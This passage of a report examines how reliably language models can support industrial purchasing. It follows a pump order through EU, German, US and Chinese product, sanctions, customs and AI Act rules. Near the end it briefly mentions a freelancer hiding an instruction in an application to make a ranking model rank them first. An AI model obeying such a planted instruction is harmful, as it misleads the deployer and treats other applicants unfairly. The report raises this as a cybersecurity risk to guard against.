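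| Predictability | The system's stated confidence shows when its answer is likely to be wrong | Confidence matched success rates better in recent models, but did not always separate right answers from wrong ones |
| Safety | When the system fails, the consequences are limited | The newest models broke rules less often, and severe violations were rare |

The consistency measure for a single task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, it is 1 if all succeed or all fail, and (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 if four succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, so a buyer needs to look at accuracy as well.

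"Safety" here is about the severity of rule violations, so it differs from a safety violation in IndustryBench. Rabanser and colleagues gave each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of those violations. For example, a system with minor violations in 4% of tasks and a system with severe violations in 1% get the same score:

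1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99

1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99

The plant might tolerate a minor paperwork error in one order out of 25, but probably not an unprotected motor in one order out of 100. Rabanser and colleagues therefore left safety out of their overall reliability score and reported violations separately. IndustryBench has a related problem because its adjustment scores every flagged answer 0, whether the error would damage a seal or kill someone.

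Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, much less than accuracy did. The study is limited, however, because it used only two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to tools for each, and a language model judged the violations. More capable models have also come out since.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for newer models. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the team estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers.

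The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. The gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 had to be right.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual result was better because many errors recurred on the same questions. This helps a buyer, who can find such an error by asking the right question once. But Kelly and colleagues also found that failing one version of a question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. A buyer who tests only one version of a request may therefore miss a version that the model gets wrong.

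About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. This could matter in purchasing because specifications often arrive as scans, drawings or product images, though most of the test pictures showed other things.

The results do not give an error rate for everyday work, because the team chose questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong and tested the models without tools. The test shows that a model can be right 97% of the time on easy questions and still be unreliable when every answer has to be right. Purchases often have this requirement, because an order with the correct material but the wrong motor is still wrong.

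### This pump on the day of the order

Suppose the plant sends a closed-book model an identical request on Monday and Tuesday. The motor's explosion-protection certificate is valid on Monday, but the certification body suspends it on Tuesday morning. The model has only the text of the request, so it cannot detect the change. Whether it approves the pump both times or rejects it both times because of the certificate, it is wrong on one of the days.

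Even a model with a perfect benchmark score could not distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in a fact that it does not have. At best, it can rightly tell the buyer to check the certificate, but someone still has to do the check.

A high score does not show that a model knows about anything that happened after its training data was collected, such as a revised standard, a change in the supplier's ownership, or a test certificate for a particular batch of steel. *IndustryLLM* acknowledges this limit of its own model: "No amount of parametric knowledge can supply a missing certificate". Parametric knowledge is what a model has learned in training. The law may also require the buyer to hold the certificate itself, in which case even a model that knew its contents could not replace it.

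The benchmark's reference answers are fixed, so if a standard changes after the benchmark is published, a model still gets full marks for giving the old threshold and loses marks for giving the new one. Unless somebody updates the benchmark, a high score can then partly reflect outdated knowledge.

A system with live access to documents could do much better, because it could look up the certificate on Tuesday, find the suspension and stop the order. The decision would then depend on the current record and the step that checks it. The benchmark score is at most evidence that the model will read the record correctly. Some facts may not be in any record, such as whether the motor in the crate is the one named on the certificate, so someone has to inspect the motor itself.

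### The case for relying on scores

Benchmark scores are still useful, most practically because they help a buyer reject weak models with little effort. If a model often recommends unsuitable materials even when the question states the hazard, a plant has little reason to spend weeks testing it. A low score is often more informative than a high one, because a model can pass simple questions and still fail at harder work, but is unlikely to do the reverse.

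Rejecting a model for a low score can also be a mistake, because a model with poor recall might still read documents well. A sensible buyer would therefore use the scores to rule out only clearly weak models.

A model's scores on some benchmarks can also help predict its scores on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used the results of many models on many tasks to estimate a smaller number of underlying abilities. These estimates predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method did. A buyer can therefore learn more from a model's results on several relevant benchmarks than from one leaderboard. But the study only tested predictions of benchmark scores, so it doesn't show how well the estimates would predict the quality of purchases.

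A supporter of AI purchasing could also call the comparison unfair because people make mistakes too. Kelly and colleagues gave four people one question from each family. The people averaged 90.8% correct, while the five best models scored 96% to 98% on the full set. The question selection favoured the people, because the team had looked for questions that models failed and removed any that fewer than three of the four people could solve. But the people had no calculators or search tools, and the team did not test their consistency over repeated tries.

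A high benchmark score is a serious argument for letting a model do work that a person does now, but a weaker one for removing the checks. Companies inspect deliveries and ask for certificates even when an experienced engineer has chosen the product. A model that makes fewer mistakes than the engineer would still have no information about what was actually delivered.

The speed of progress is the strongest reason for optimism. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 49.7% of the question families in *Humanity's First Exam*, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 73.7%. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency lagged, but that models had clearly improved at judging their own confidence and following rules. The spring 2026 results probably understate how well the best current models perform.

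### Which gaps better models can close

Better models will probably close much of the gap in performance between test questions and similar new ones. For example, a model that can work out why a material fails in hydrochloric acid depends less on having seen the exact question before. Better models should also help with the plant's own questions, because they are more likely to detect that a request omits the acid's temperature or gives two different lengths. The plant can test whether a particular model does this reliably.

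A better model will improve only part of the deployed system. It may read scanned data sheets more accurately and answer more consistently when a request is reworded. But if the document store contains only the old edition of a standard, the model cannot compensate unless it detects the problem and has access to the new edition. The plant has to maintain its own documents, access rights and software checks, whichever model it uses.

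A model can give a generally correct answer without having the current facts of a particular purchase, and no improvement in its knowledge can supply those facts. They have to come from evidence outside the model. A more capable model can speed up the work by requesting certificates, comparing type numbers and pointing out missing pages, but if the supplier never sends the certificate, even a perfect model cannot confirm that the motor is safe for the pump room.

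## Reviewing a purchase under the law of each jurisdiction

The first task of a jurisdiction-specific review is to work out which laws apply, because they determine what evidence the German plant needs to request about its pump. A purchase request rarely contains enough information for this. The request for an acid pump leaves out who will count as the importer, who owns the supplier and where the pump may go if the plant later sells it. A language model can help with the research, but only people and companies can be held legally responsible for the purchase.

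### Finding the laws that apply

The review has four steps:

1. List every place the purchase touches: where the maker and the seller are, who imports the product, where it will be used and where it may go afterwards. Include the owners of both companies and the banks that handle the payment, because sanctions can reach a purchase through them.
2. For each place, list the rules on the product, the supplier and the import.
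3. For each rule, name the person or company that is legally answerable.
4. Assign a reviewer who is qualified in that area of law and who checks the purchase against the current official text.

A buyer who skips the first step and asks a model whether the pump is "compliant" may get an answer under whichever country's law the model happened to assume. For the pump, the list could start like this:

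| Place | Connection to the purchase | Rules to check |
|---|---|---|
| China | Maker and seller | Export controls |
| European Union | Import and supply | Machinery, explosion protection, sanctions, customs |
| Germany | Place of use | Workplace safety |
| United States | A US parent company, US staff who handle the order, or a payment through a US bank | US sanctions |
| Any later destination | Resale, or transfer to another site | Export controls, and that country's own product rules |

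The export controls in the last row are easy to forget. EU controls cover many chemical pumps that have several seals or no shaft seal, if the parts that touch the liquid are made of a resistant material such as a fluoropolymer, because such pumps are also useful for making chemical weapons. A good pump for hydrochloric acid may well fit this description, so the plant could need a licence to send it to a sister site outside the EU. China has similar controls, which could delay the original delivery. A model that recommends the ideal lining for the acid may therefore be recommending a controlled product.

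One reviewer will rarely be qualified to check the whole list. The plant might need an engineer who knows explosion protection, a sanctions specialist and a customs broker. One of them, or a buyer with the authority to stop the order, should be responsible for the whole list. Otherwise each specialist can correctly approve their own part while nobody checks the export licence.

### The pump under EU product law

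The main product law for the pump will soon be the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive, which member states had to turn into national law. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, explains that the Regulation applies directly in member states.

Under the Regulation, a machine must meet the essential health and safety requirements before anyone may supply it or put it into service. The manufacturer assesses the machine, compiles the technical documentation, draws up an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. Special assessment procedures apply to listed machines, such as certain saws and presses. Pumps are not listed, so a pump manufacturer can normally do the whole assessment itself. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, the buyer then receives a declaration rather than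 a certification, so a model is wrong if it describes this pump's CE marking as proof of independent testing.

If the plant orders directly from China, it may itself be the importer. The European Union defines an importer as a person or company established in the EU that places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. Placing on the market means supplying the product for the first time, for distribution or use. It is unclear whether a company that buys one pump for its own use does this, so the reviewer should settle the question before the plant orders. If an EU dealer brings in the pump and sells it to the plant, the dealer is the importer.

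The importer must make sure that the manufacturer has carried out the assessment and drawn up the technical documentation. The pump must carry the CE marking, a type designation and the manufacturer's contact details, and come with instructions and the declaration of conformity. The importer must add its own name and address and keep a copy of the declaration for at least ten years. If the importer has reason to believe that the pump does not conform, it must hold the pump back.

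Using a language model could make this last duty harder for a company to avoid. If the model's output includes a warning that the declaration names a different pump type, and the buyer orders the pump anyway, the company would struggle to argue that it had no reason for doubt, because the warning would be in its own records. Penalties vary by member state and can include criminal ones for serious infringements.

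The supplier might also offer the pump without a motor to save on shipping. The pump may then count as partly completed machinery, which comes with a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions instead of a declaration of conformity. If the plant adds a motor and puts the combined machine into service for its own use, the plant can become the manufacturer, with all the manufacturer's duties. A buyer comparing two quotes could easily see the lower price and miss these added duties.

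The Machinery Regulation does not apply to risks that a more specific EU law covers, so the explosion risk from the solvent vapour falls under Directive 2014/34/EU. This is one of the two "ATEX" directives, named after the French for explosive atmospheres. The other, Directive 1999/92/EC, requires the employer to divide hazardous areas into zones. In Zone 1, an explosive mixture of vapour and air is likely to form occasionally during normal operation. In Zone 2, an explosive mixture is unlikely to form during normal operation and would last only a short time if one does.

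An electric motor for Zone 1 needs a type examination by a notified body, an organisation appointed by a member state for such work. For Zone 2, the manufacturer may assess the motor itself. A missing independent certificate can therefore be a serious defect or lawful, depending on the plant's zone plan, which the model can use only if someone supplies it. The directive also covers the pump, because a hot bearing can ignite vapour, so a valid certificate for the motor does not show that the complete unit complies.

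### Six days in January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The first published version gave 14 January, and the EU corrected it within a week, in July 2023. Taylor Wessing's *New rules for machinery products* (2023), a law firm's note from the following month, still gives the old date, as does Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026), which attributes its report to the Cypriot labour inspectorate. A model can pick up the wrong date from its training data or from a current web search.

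The difference in dates matters because the two laws do not overlap. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that manufacturers apply only the Directive until 19 January and only the Regulation from the next day. A pump that enters the EU market on 16 January therefore still needs documents under the Directive, and a buyer who relied on the earlier date would wrongly reject them.

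If the plant orders its pump in December 2026 for delivery from China in February, the documents should follow the Regulation. The applicable law depends on when the individual pump was first placed on the EU market, not on when the plant ordered it. A pump that a dealer placed on the EU market before 20 January, in conformity with the Directive, may still be sold afterwards. According to DGUV, a supplier unsure about the delivery date can cite both laws in one declaration if the product technically meets the requirements.

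Even an official text can be out of date. The EU's consolidated version of 29 May 2026 has the correct starting date, but it carries a notice that it is a documentation tool without legal effect. It also predates an amendment that came into force on 27 July. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the amendment changes how EU law treats machines in which AI performs a safety function. The change does not affect an ordinary pump, but a reviewer who relied on the consolidated version when buying a robot would miss it. The reviewer should note which version they used and check the EU's Official Journal for later amendments.

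### The same motor in Houston

Suppose the company wants to install the same pump in an identical pump room at its sister plant in Houston. The motor has a valid EU type-examination certificate for Zone 1. Is that certificate enough to allow the motor to be installed in Houston?

In Germany, a motor with a CE marking and an EU certificate can be used in a room where flammable vapour may be present, provided that its marking suits the zone, the vapour and the temperature at which that vapour ignites. Those documents are not enough in Houston, because US federal workplace rules generally require electrical equipment in such a room to be approved for that class of hazardous location. This usually means certification by a testing laboratory recognised by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. A language model's answer that the motor is acceptable at both plants would therefore be wrong for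 Houston, even though the motor is equally safe in both rooms.

"The United States" is also too broad an entry for the reviewer's list. About twenty states, including California, run their own workplace safety programmes for private employers. These must be at least as effective as the federal programme, which covers Texas, and can be stricter. Electrical installations in most of the country follow the National Electrical Code, which a private association revises every three years. A new edition becomes law only when a state or city adopts it, often with local changes, so two plants can be under different editions. A model that quotes the newest edition may be quoting text that is not yet law at either site.

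Machinery law also differs within the United Kingdom. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, the EU Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit arrangement for trade there. Great Britain has its own machinery regulations. A reviewer therefore needs the site's address, because the country alone may not determine which law applies.

### What GB and GB/T standards require

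Chinese national standards usually carry the prefix GB or GB/T. GB marks a mandatory standard, which China uses for matters such as health, safety and environmental protection. No one may make, sell or import a product in China unless it meets the mandatory standards that apply to it. GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies are free to ignore unless something else makes it binding, such as a contract, a regulation that refers to it, or a manufacturer's public claim to follow it.

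The prefix of a Chinese standard doesn't always show whether its requirements are optional. China's main series of standards for equipment in explosive atmospheres changed from GB (mandatory) to GB/T (voluntary) in 2021. But explosion-protected motors still need compulsory certification before sale in China, and that certification relies on the series. A model that relies on the prefix alone might wrongly describe these requirements as optional to a buyer in Shanghai.

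Neither prefix affects whether the pump is lawful at the German plant. A Chinese supplier may quote a GB/T standard for the steel or the bolts, and the buyer can make it a term of the contract. The supplier must then meet that standard, but it does not replace any EU requirement.

All of the standards in *IndustryBench* are from the GB/T series, so they are not binding by default even in China. Its safety check covers clauses that the source text treats as mandatory, but in a GB/T standard such a clause is a condition for claiming to meet the standard rather than a legal duty. The check can therefore flag a lawful answer as a safety violation. It can also miss a conflict with a mandatory GB standard that the source did not mention.

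Translating the questions does not change the legal setting. When models answered in English, the safety check still compared their answers with the original Chinese text. Ding and colleagues state that the benchmark does not represent ISO, German or American standards, or the regulations of other regions, so an English score is not evidence about European or American purchasing.

Much of the technical knowledge applies in every jurisdiction. Hydrochloric acid attacks stainless steel everywhere, and an anti-static hose is sensible wherever dust can explode. A good score is therefore some evidence that a model can help with the engineering, but the legal review has to start again for each jurisdiction.

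### Sanctions and a name the software missed

A purchase can be illegal because of the supplier, even if the product is lawful. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the US sanctions list, and US persons may not deal with anyone whose property it has blocked. In February 2015, OFAC added a Slovenian software company, SIS d.o.o., and its majority owner to the list. Apple, which sold SIS's apps in its App Store, screened its developers against the new entries the same day, but its screening software found no match.

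OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) reports that Apple's screening tool failed to match "SIS DOO", the name in Apple's records, with "SIS d.o.o.", the name on the sanctions list. The letters "d.o.o." only mean a limited company, and the address in Apple's records matched the one on the list. Apple also had the owner's full name but did not screen it, because the owner was recorded as an account administrator and Apple screened only people recorded as developers. Apple took two years to find the match, and it kept making payments for some of the blocked apps even after that.

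Civil liability under US sanctions is strict, so a company can be liable even if it was careful and did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned party. Fault does affect the size of the penalty. Apple had collected $1,152,868 from customers for the apps. Because Apple reported the case itself and OFAC judged it non-egregious, the penalty calculation started at half of that sum, $576,434, and Apple settled for $466,912. OFAC did not include the software's error among its three reasons for leniency, and it treated the "multiple points of failure" in Apple's compliance programme as a sign of reckless disregard.

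The Report on Supply Chain Compliance (2020) compares Apple's case with the earlier case of Cobham Holdings, which also paid a penalty after it screened a customer, found no match and sold to it. Relying on the software's result is not a defence to strict liability.

OFAC (2026) describes a more recent case with a different kind of software failure. The broker TradeStation used two layers of software to block customers in sanctioned places. One layer checked the location of TradeStation's own US server instead of the customer's location. An employee switched off the other for an update and forgot to switch it back on. The daily alerts then stopped because nobody had renewed the subscription, and the compliance staff took no action for eight months. TradeStation paid $1,110,661 over 481 trades, and OFAC warned companies against a "set it and forget it" approach.

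The case closest to purchasing did not involve a software error. The freight forwarder Fracht needed a plane to carry goods from Mexico to Argentina. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.6 million penalty for sanctions violations*, Fracht hired a blocked Venezuelan state airline without the sanctions screening and legal review that its own policies required. The aircraft was also under sanctions, and an Iranian company operated it. Fracht settled for $1,610,775, according to JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight*, which was 75% of the base penalty and legal maximum of $2,147,700. Apple paid less than 1% of its maximum. The cases differ in many ways, but Fracht had not reported the violations itself, and OFAC found that it had acted with reckless disregard.

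An American owner can bring the German plant's purchases under US law. Willkie's *Wisconsin-based company settles Iran-related apparent violations* (2026) reports that the Wisconsin scale maker Rice Lake settled a case over Iran in August 2026 that involved its Italian subsidiary. US law could also apply to an American manager at the plant. Hogan Lovells' *OFAC settles $3.7 million enforcement action for apparent violations of Syria sanctions* describes a US person who paid for work in Syrian companies, and notes that US persons can be liable even if they live and work abroad.

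EU sanctions, by contrast, usually excuse a company that did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking them. A clean result from a suitable screening tool could support that defence, but the defence would be much weaker if the company's own files contained a matching address, as Apple's did.

Language models might well improve this part of the review. A current model could probably easily make the comparison that Apple's tool got wrong, and a model can also compare addresses, directors and trading names in several languages. The reviewer would still have to give the model all of those details and the current list. Apple already had the information that would have revealed the match, but its process did not use it.

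### Forced labour and customs codes

Suppose the Houston plant imports the pump, and the plastic in its casing started as resin from a factory in Xinjiang. US law presumes that goods made even partly in Xinjiang involve forced labour, and bars their import. The presumption also covers goods from companies on a published list, wherever their factories are. To overcome it, the importer must present clear and convincing evidence that no forced labour was involved.

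The pump's data sheet does not show whether forced labour was used several steps up the supply chain. A model can draft questions to the pump maker and compare its suppliers' invoices, but if the pump maker cannot name the resin factory, the model has nothing to check. A statement that the model found no evidence of forced labour would be true, but it would not help the importer, who carries the burden of proof.

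The German plant does not yet face an equivalent ban. The EU regulation against products made with forced labour applies from 14 December 2027. It does not presume that goods from a particular region are made with forced labour, and authorities must establish a violation before banning a product. The same casing could therefore be stopped at the port of Houston and enter Hamburg lawfully. A framework contract that runs into 2028 should already require the supplier to disclose the resin's origin.

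Every imported product needs a customs code, which determines the duty and can trigger other controls. The first six digits are standardized internationally. The usual industrial centrifugal pump falls under 8413.70, while a diaphragm pump, which moves liquid by flexing a membrane, falls under 8413.50. If the request is only for an "acid pump", a model has to guess between them or ask.

Countries add their own digits to the six-digit international customs code, so the same pump has different full codes in Germany and the United States. The duty may also depend on where the pump was made. A test that checks only the first six digits would overstate how often a model gets the duty right. Buyers who test a model on customs work should score the complete national code and record whether the model asked for missing facts.

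US importers must use *reasonable care* when they classify goods, meaning the care a sensible importer would take in the circumstances. This standard leaves more room for using software than strict liability does. An importer who gave the model a full product description, checked its suggestion against the tariff and asked a broker about a doubtful case has a decent argument that it took reasonable care, even if the code turns out to be wrong, but that argument is poor if it only copied the model's first answer. For a product it buys often, the company can ask customs for a binding ruling in advance, which protects it better than relying on a model's confidence in its answer.

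The rules differ enough that a reviewer should record the standard of fault next to each one:

| Rule | Who is answerable | When liability arises | Whether reliance on software helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery rules | Manufacturer and importer, each for their own duties | Breach of a duty; national law sets the penalties | Depends on national law |
| US sanctions | The US person involved | A prohibited dealing, even without knowledge | Not as a defence; a sound compliance programme can reduce the penalty |
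| EU sanctions | The person or company making the deal | Knowledge, or reasonable cause to suspect | Possibly, if the check was suitable and nothing else raised suspicion |
| US forced-labour ban | Importer | The importer cannot rebut the presumption | No |
| US customs classification | Importer | Lack of reasonable care | Only as part of a careful process |

These rules apply no matter how the company reached its decision. Laws specific to AI, or to orders that software places by itself, can add duties.

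### How well models judge legal compliance

The best direct evidence comes from a related field. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge if a product's documents meet the EU's AI Act. A small OpenAI model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented AI systems with uses such as credit scoring and emergency dispatch. Its instructions called for a third of the excerpts to comply with the Act and for each of the others to violate a particular article.

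Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, reviewed the excerpts. Three of them rated each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Ten models then did the same task, and the team compared their ratings with the median of the three human ratings. The table shows results for four of the models. A positive number in the last column means the model was more lenient than the human reviewers.

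| Model | Agreement with the experts (weighted kappa) | Rank correlation | Average difference in rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.458 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.742 |

The best models performed strongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The experts could consult other sources, while the models had only the documents and the article. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other three models in the table from 2025, so current models are probably better.

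The weaker models tended to rate compliance too high, which is the more dangerous error for a buyer. The o3 mini model gave a higher rating than the experts on 54.2% of the excerpts and a lower one on only 1.7%. GPT-4o ranked the excerpts roughly correctly, and slightly better than GPT-5 did, but its ratings were too high overall. A company that accepted every document rated 4 or more would therefore accept too many. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its other results got worse. Anyone choosing a model for compliance work should check whether it tends to rate too high or too low.

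The experts often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement. One excerpt about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s. Much of the disagreement came from two reviewers, one consistently strict and the other consistently lenient, and without them alpha rises to 0.786. The figures 0.863 and 0.651 do not show that the model is better than the lawyers, because the measures differ and a median smooths out individual quirks. But the disagreement shows that approval by one human reviewer does not guarantee the right legal answer either.

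For the pump, the main limitation is that each model received the article it had to apply. No model had to identify the relevant laws, determine whether the company was an importer or check whether the text was still in force. The excerpts were invented, although the experts found most of them plausible, and none dealt with machinery, sanctions or customs. The study supports using a good model to compare a document with a known requirement. It offers little evidence about the first steps of the review, where overlooking a country or relying on a superseded law can make all the later work irrelevant.

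Invented legal sources are a separate risk. In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal contracts, dismissed a protest because the bidder's filings cited decisions that do not exist. A reviewer can quickly detect an invented decision or article by looking it up. It takes more skill to notice that a real article does not support the model's conclusion, or that it applies to manufacturers when the buyer is an importer. Model-written legal advice should therefore link each conclusion to a passage in an official text, and the reviewer should read that passage.

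### What the reviewer signs

A signature under the word "compliant" is nearly worthless, because nobody can later tell what the reviewer checked. For the pump, a more useful statement might read:

> On 4 December 2026, I reviewed the order for one HX-40 pump with motor, for Zone 1 of our pump room in Germany, with delivery in February 2027. Our company is the importer. I checked the EU rules on machinery and explosive atmospheres in the versions listed in the file. The supplier, its owners and its bank did not appear on today's EU and US sanctions lists. The supplier must still send a declaration of conformity under Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 before we install the pump. This review does not cover customs, which our broker is checking, or use outside Germany.

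The file should contain the supplier's full legal name and registration number, the documents reviewed and the official texts consulted. If a language model found a rule or summarised a document, the file should also include its output so that others can trace errors. The reviewer signs a statement covering only their own field. This statement is the buyer's internal record and does not transfer the company's legal duties to the reviewer.

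The date matters for old purchases as well as new ones. The United States lifted its sanctions on Syria in 2025, but OFAC still pursued TradeStation for trades made before then. If an authority asks in 2030 about the pump, the company will need to show what the law was in 2026 and what the company knew then.

A review also expires when one of its facts changes:

| Change | What to review again |
|---|---|
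| A new entry on a sanctions list | All suppliers with open orders or payments |
| New owners, a new bank or a new trading name at the supplier | Sanctions |
| A different motor, pump type or lining | Product rules, customs code, export controls and the origin of materials |
| Delivery moves past the starting date of a new law | The documents that the new law requires |
| A different importer or delivery route | Who is answerable, customs and sanctions |
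| Transfer of the pump to another site | The complete list of places and rules |

The ownership row would have helped Apple. Within two months of the designation, SIS transferred some of its apps to a company founded days after the designation, and it later transferred the rest to another company. Apple allowed both transfers without further screening. A supplier may have an innocent reason for requesting payment to a new company halfway through an order, but the buyer should stop the payment until someone has repeated the check.

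If the plant orders a second HX-40 for the same room in March 2027, the reviewer can reuse the engineering assessment and concentrate on what may have changed. A model is well suited to comparing the two files and listing the differences. The reviewer then has to check the sanctions lists again, confirm that the laws in the file are still current, and make sure the new declaration belongs to the new pump.

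## Legal duties of a company that buys with a language model

The review of the pump covers the goods, the supplier and the import. Separate rules apply to the company's use of AI, and complying with one set does not satisfy the other. The plant could follow every AI rule and still install a motor without explosion protection, or it could buy a pump that meets every requirement but unlawfully use a model to choose the freelance technician who installs it.

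The main law on using a language model is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and most of its duties apply to *high-risk* systems. A company is a *provider* if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that uses the system in its work is a *deployer*. A plant that subscribes to a finished purchasing assistant is a deployer, but a plant that builds its own assistant on a vendor's model is probably the provider as well.

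### Is a purchasing assistant high-risk?

A system is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its intended purpose, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The annex covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses of AI, does not include buying equipment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, so an authority cannot add purchasing by analogy. The full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* also has no entry for the awarding of public contracts, although *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) mentions it as one of the areas.

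Some tasks in a purchasing department do come close to a listed use, mainly when the supplier is an individual:

| Task for the model | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Choosing a pump or checking its data sheet | No |
| Checking the credit of a supplier that is a company | No |
| Checking the personal finances of a self-employed supplier | Yes, if the purpose is to judge creditworthiness |
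| Ranking freelance technicians for a maintenance job | Probably, as selection of people for work |
| Choosing spare parts for a waterworks | Probably not, because the model does not help run the water supply |

The draft guidelines are not entirely clear about sole traders. They treat sole traders as natural persons even in their commercial activity. But in one example, a system that scores the credit of a business owner who has no separate legal entity does not evaluate a natural person, provided that it uses only business data. A buyer who relies on this example should keep personal data out of the credit check and document that it did so.

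Adding a human signature does not take a listed use out of the high-risk category, but the Act exempts some limited tasks within the listed uses. *High-risk AI systems*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, lists four: a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting departures from earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, and preparing for an assessment. Copying the expiry dates of freelancers' welding certificates into a table would probably qualify. Scoring the freelancers on their past behaviour would probably be profiling, which rules out all four exemptions. Dividing the ranking among several AI agents does not avoid the high-risk category either, because the European Commission treats components that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

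The safety-component route is harder to assess. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, classes as a safety component any AI system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety". Read alone, this could cover an assistant that recommends the wrong motor. But for this route to apply, the system must also be part of a product covered by one of the listed EU product laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must need a third-party assessment. The purchasing assistant is office software and not part of the pump. An AI controller that cuts the motor's power when it detects solvent vapour could well be a safety component, but that would be a question about the goods being bought.

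The pump assistant is therefore very probably not high-risk, even though a wrong motor can kill several people and a wrong credit score usually cannot. The Act classifies systems by their intended use, and the safety of the pump room falls mainly under product and workplace law. This conclusion rests partly on a draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

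### If the company also ranks freelancers

Suppose the plant also buys a high-risk tool that ranks freelance technicians. The July amendment postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety components. If the provider put the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only if the tool's design changes significantly afterwards. A plant that buys an existing tool should therefore ask when it was first put on the market and how the provider will handle updates.

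*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the deployer's duties. The plant must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months and tell the technicians that it is using the system on them. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

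The plant has these duties even if it bought the tool ready-made. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes repeated cases of deployers treating them as the vendor's job.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this duty falls on the provider, although the bias arises at the deployer, where workload and company habits can contribute to it. Even if the vendor puts a warning on the screen, the reviewer needs enough time to open the certificates, which only the plant can provide. Whether such oversight catches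 errors is a separate, empirical question.

The plant can also become a provider by accident. If it uses the pump assistant, which is not high-risk, to rank freelancers, it changes the assistant's intended purpose to a high-risk one and takes over the provider's duties. Under European Union law, the original vendor must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A buyer should check the terms for that statement before using the assistant for a new purpose.

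### Why an accuracy figure does not establish conformity

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare the systems' accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. It also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmark development. A vendor might therefore present a benchmark score as proof that its tool complies with the Act.

Even if the plant's own test confirms the 94% agreement with expert assessors stated in the ranking tool's instructions, the tool could still fail the Act in several ways that may not affect that figure. A freelancer might hide an instruction in an application that makes the model rank it first, which would be a cybersecurity failure, covered separately in the same article. The ranking might change after a harmless rewording, or the tool might keep no logs.

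An agreement rate of 94% may also be too low. The Act sets no general minimum but requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* ties to the intended purpose and the state of the art. That rate might be enough for sorting applications into folders, but not for rejecting people without further review.

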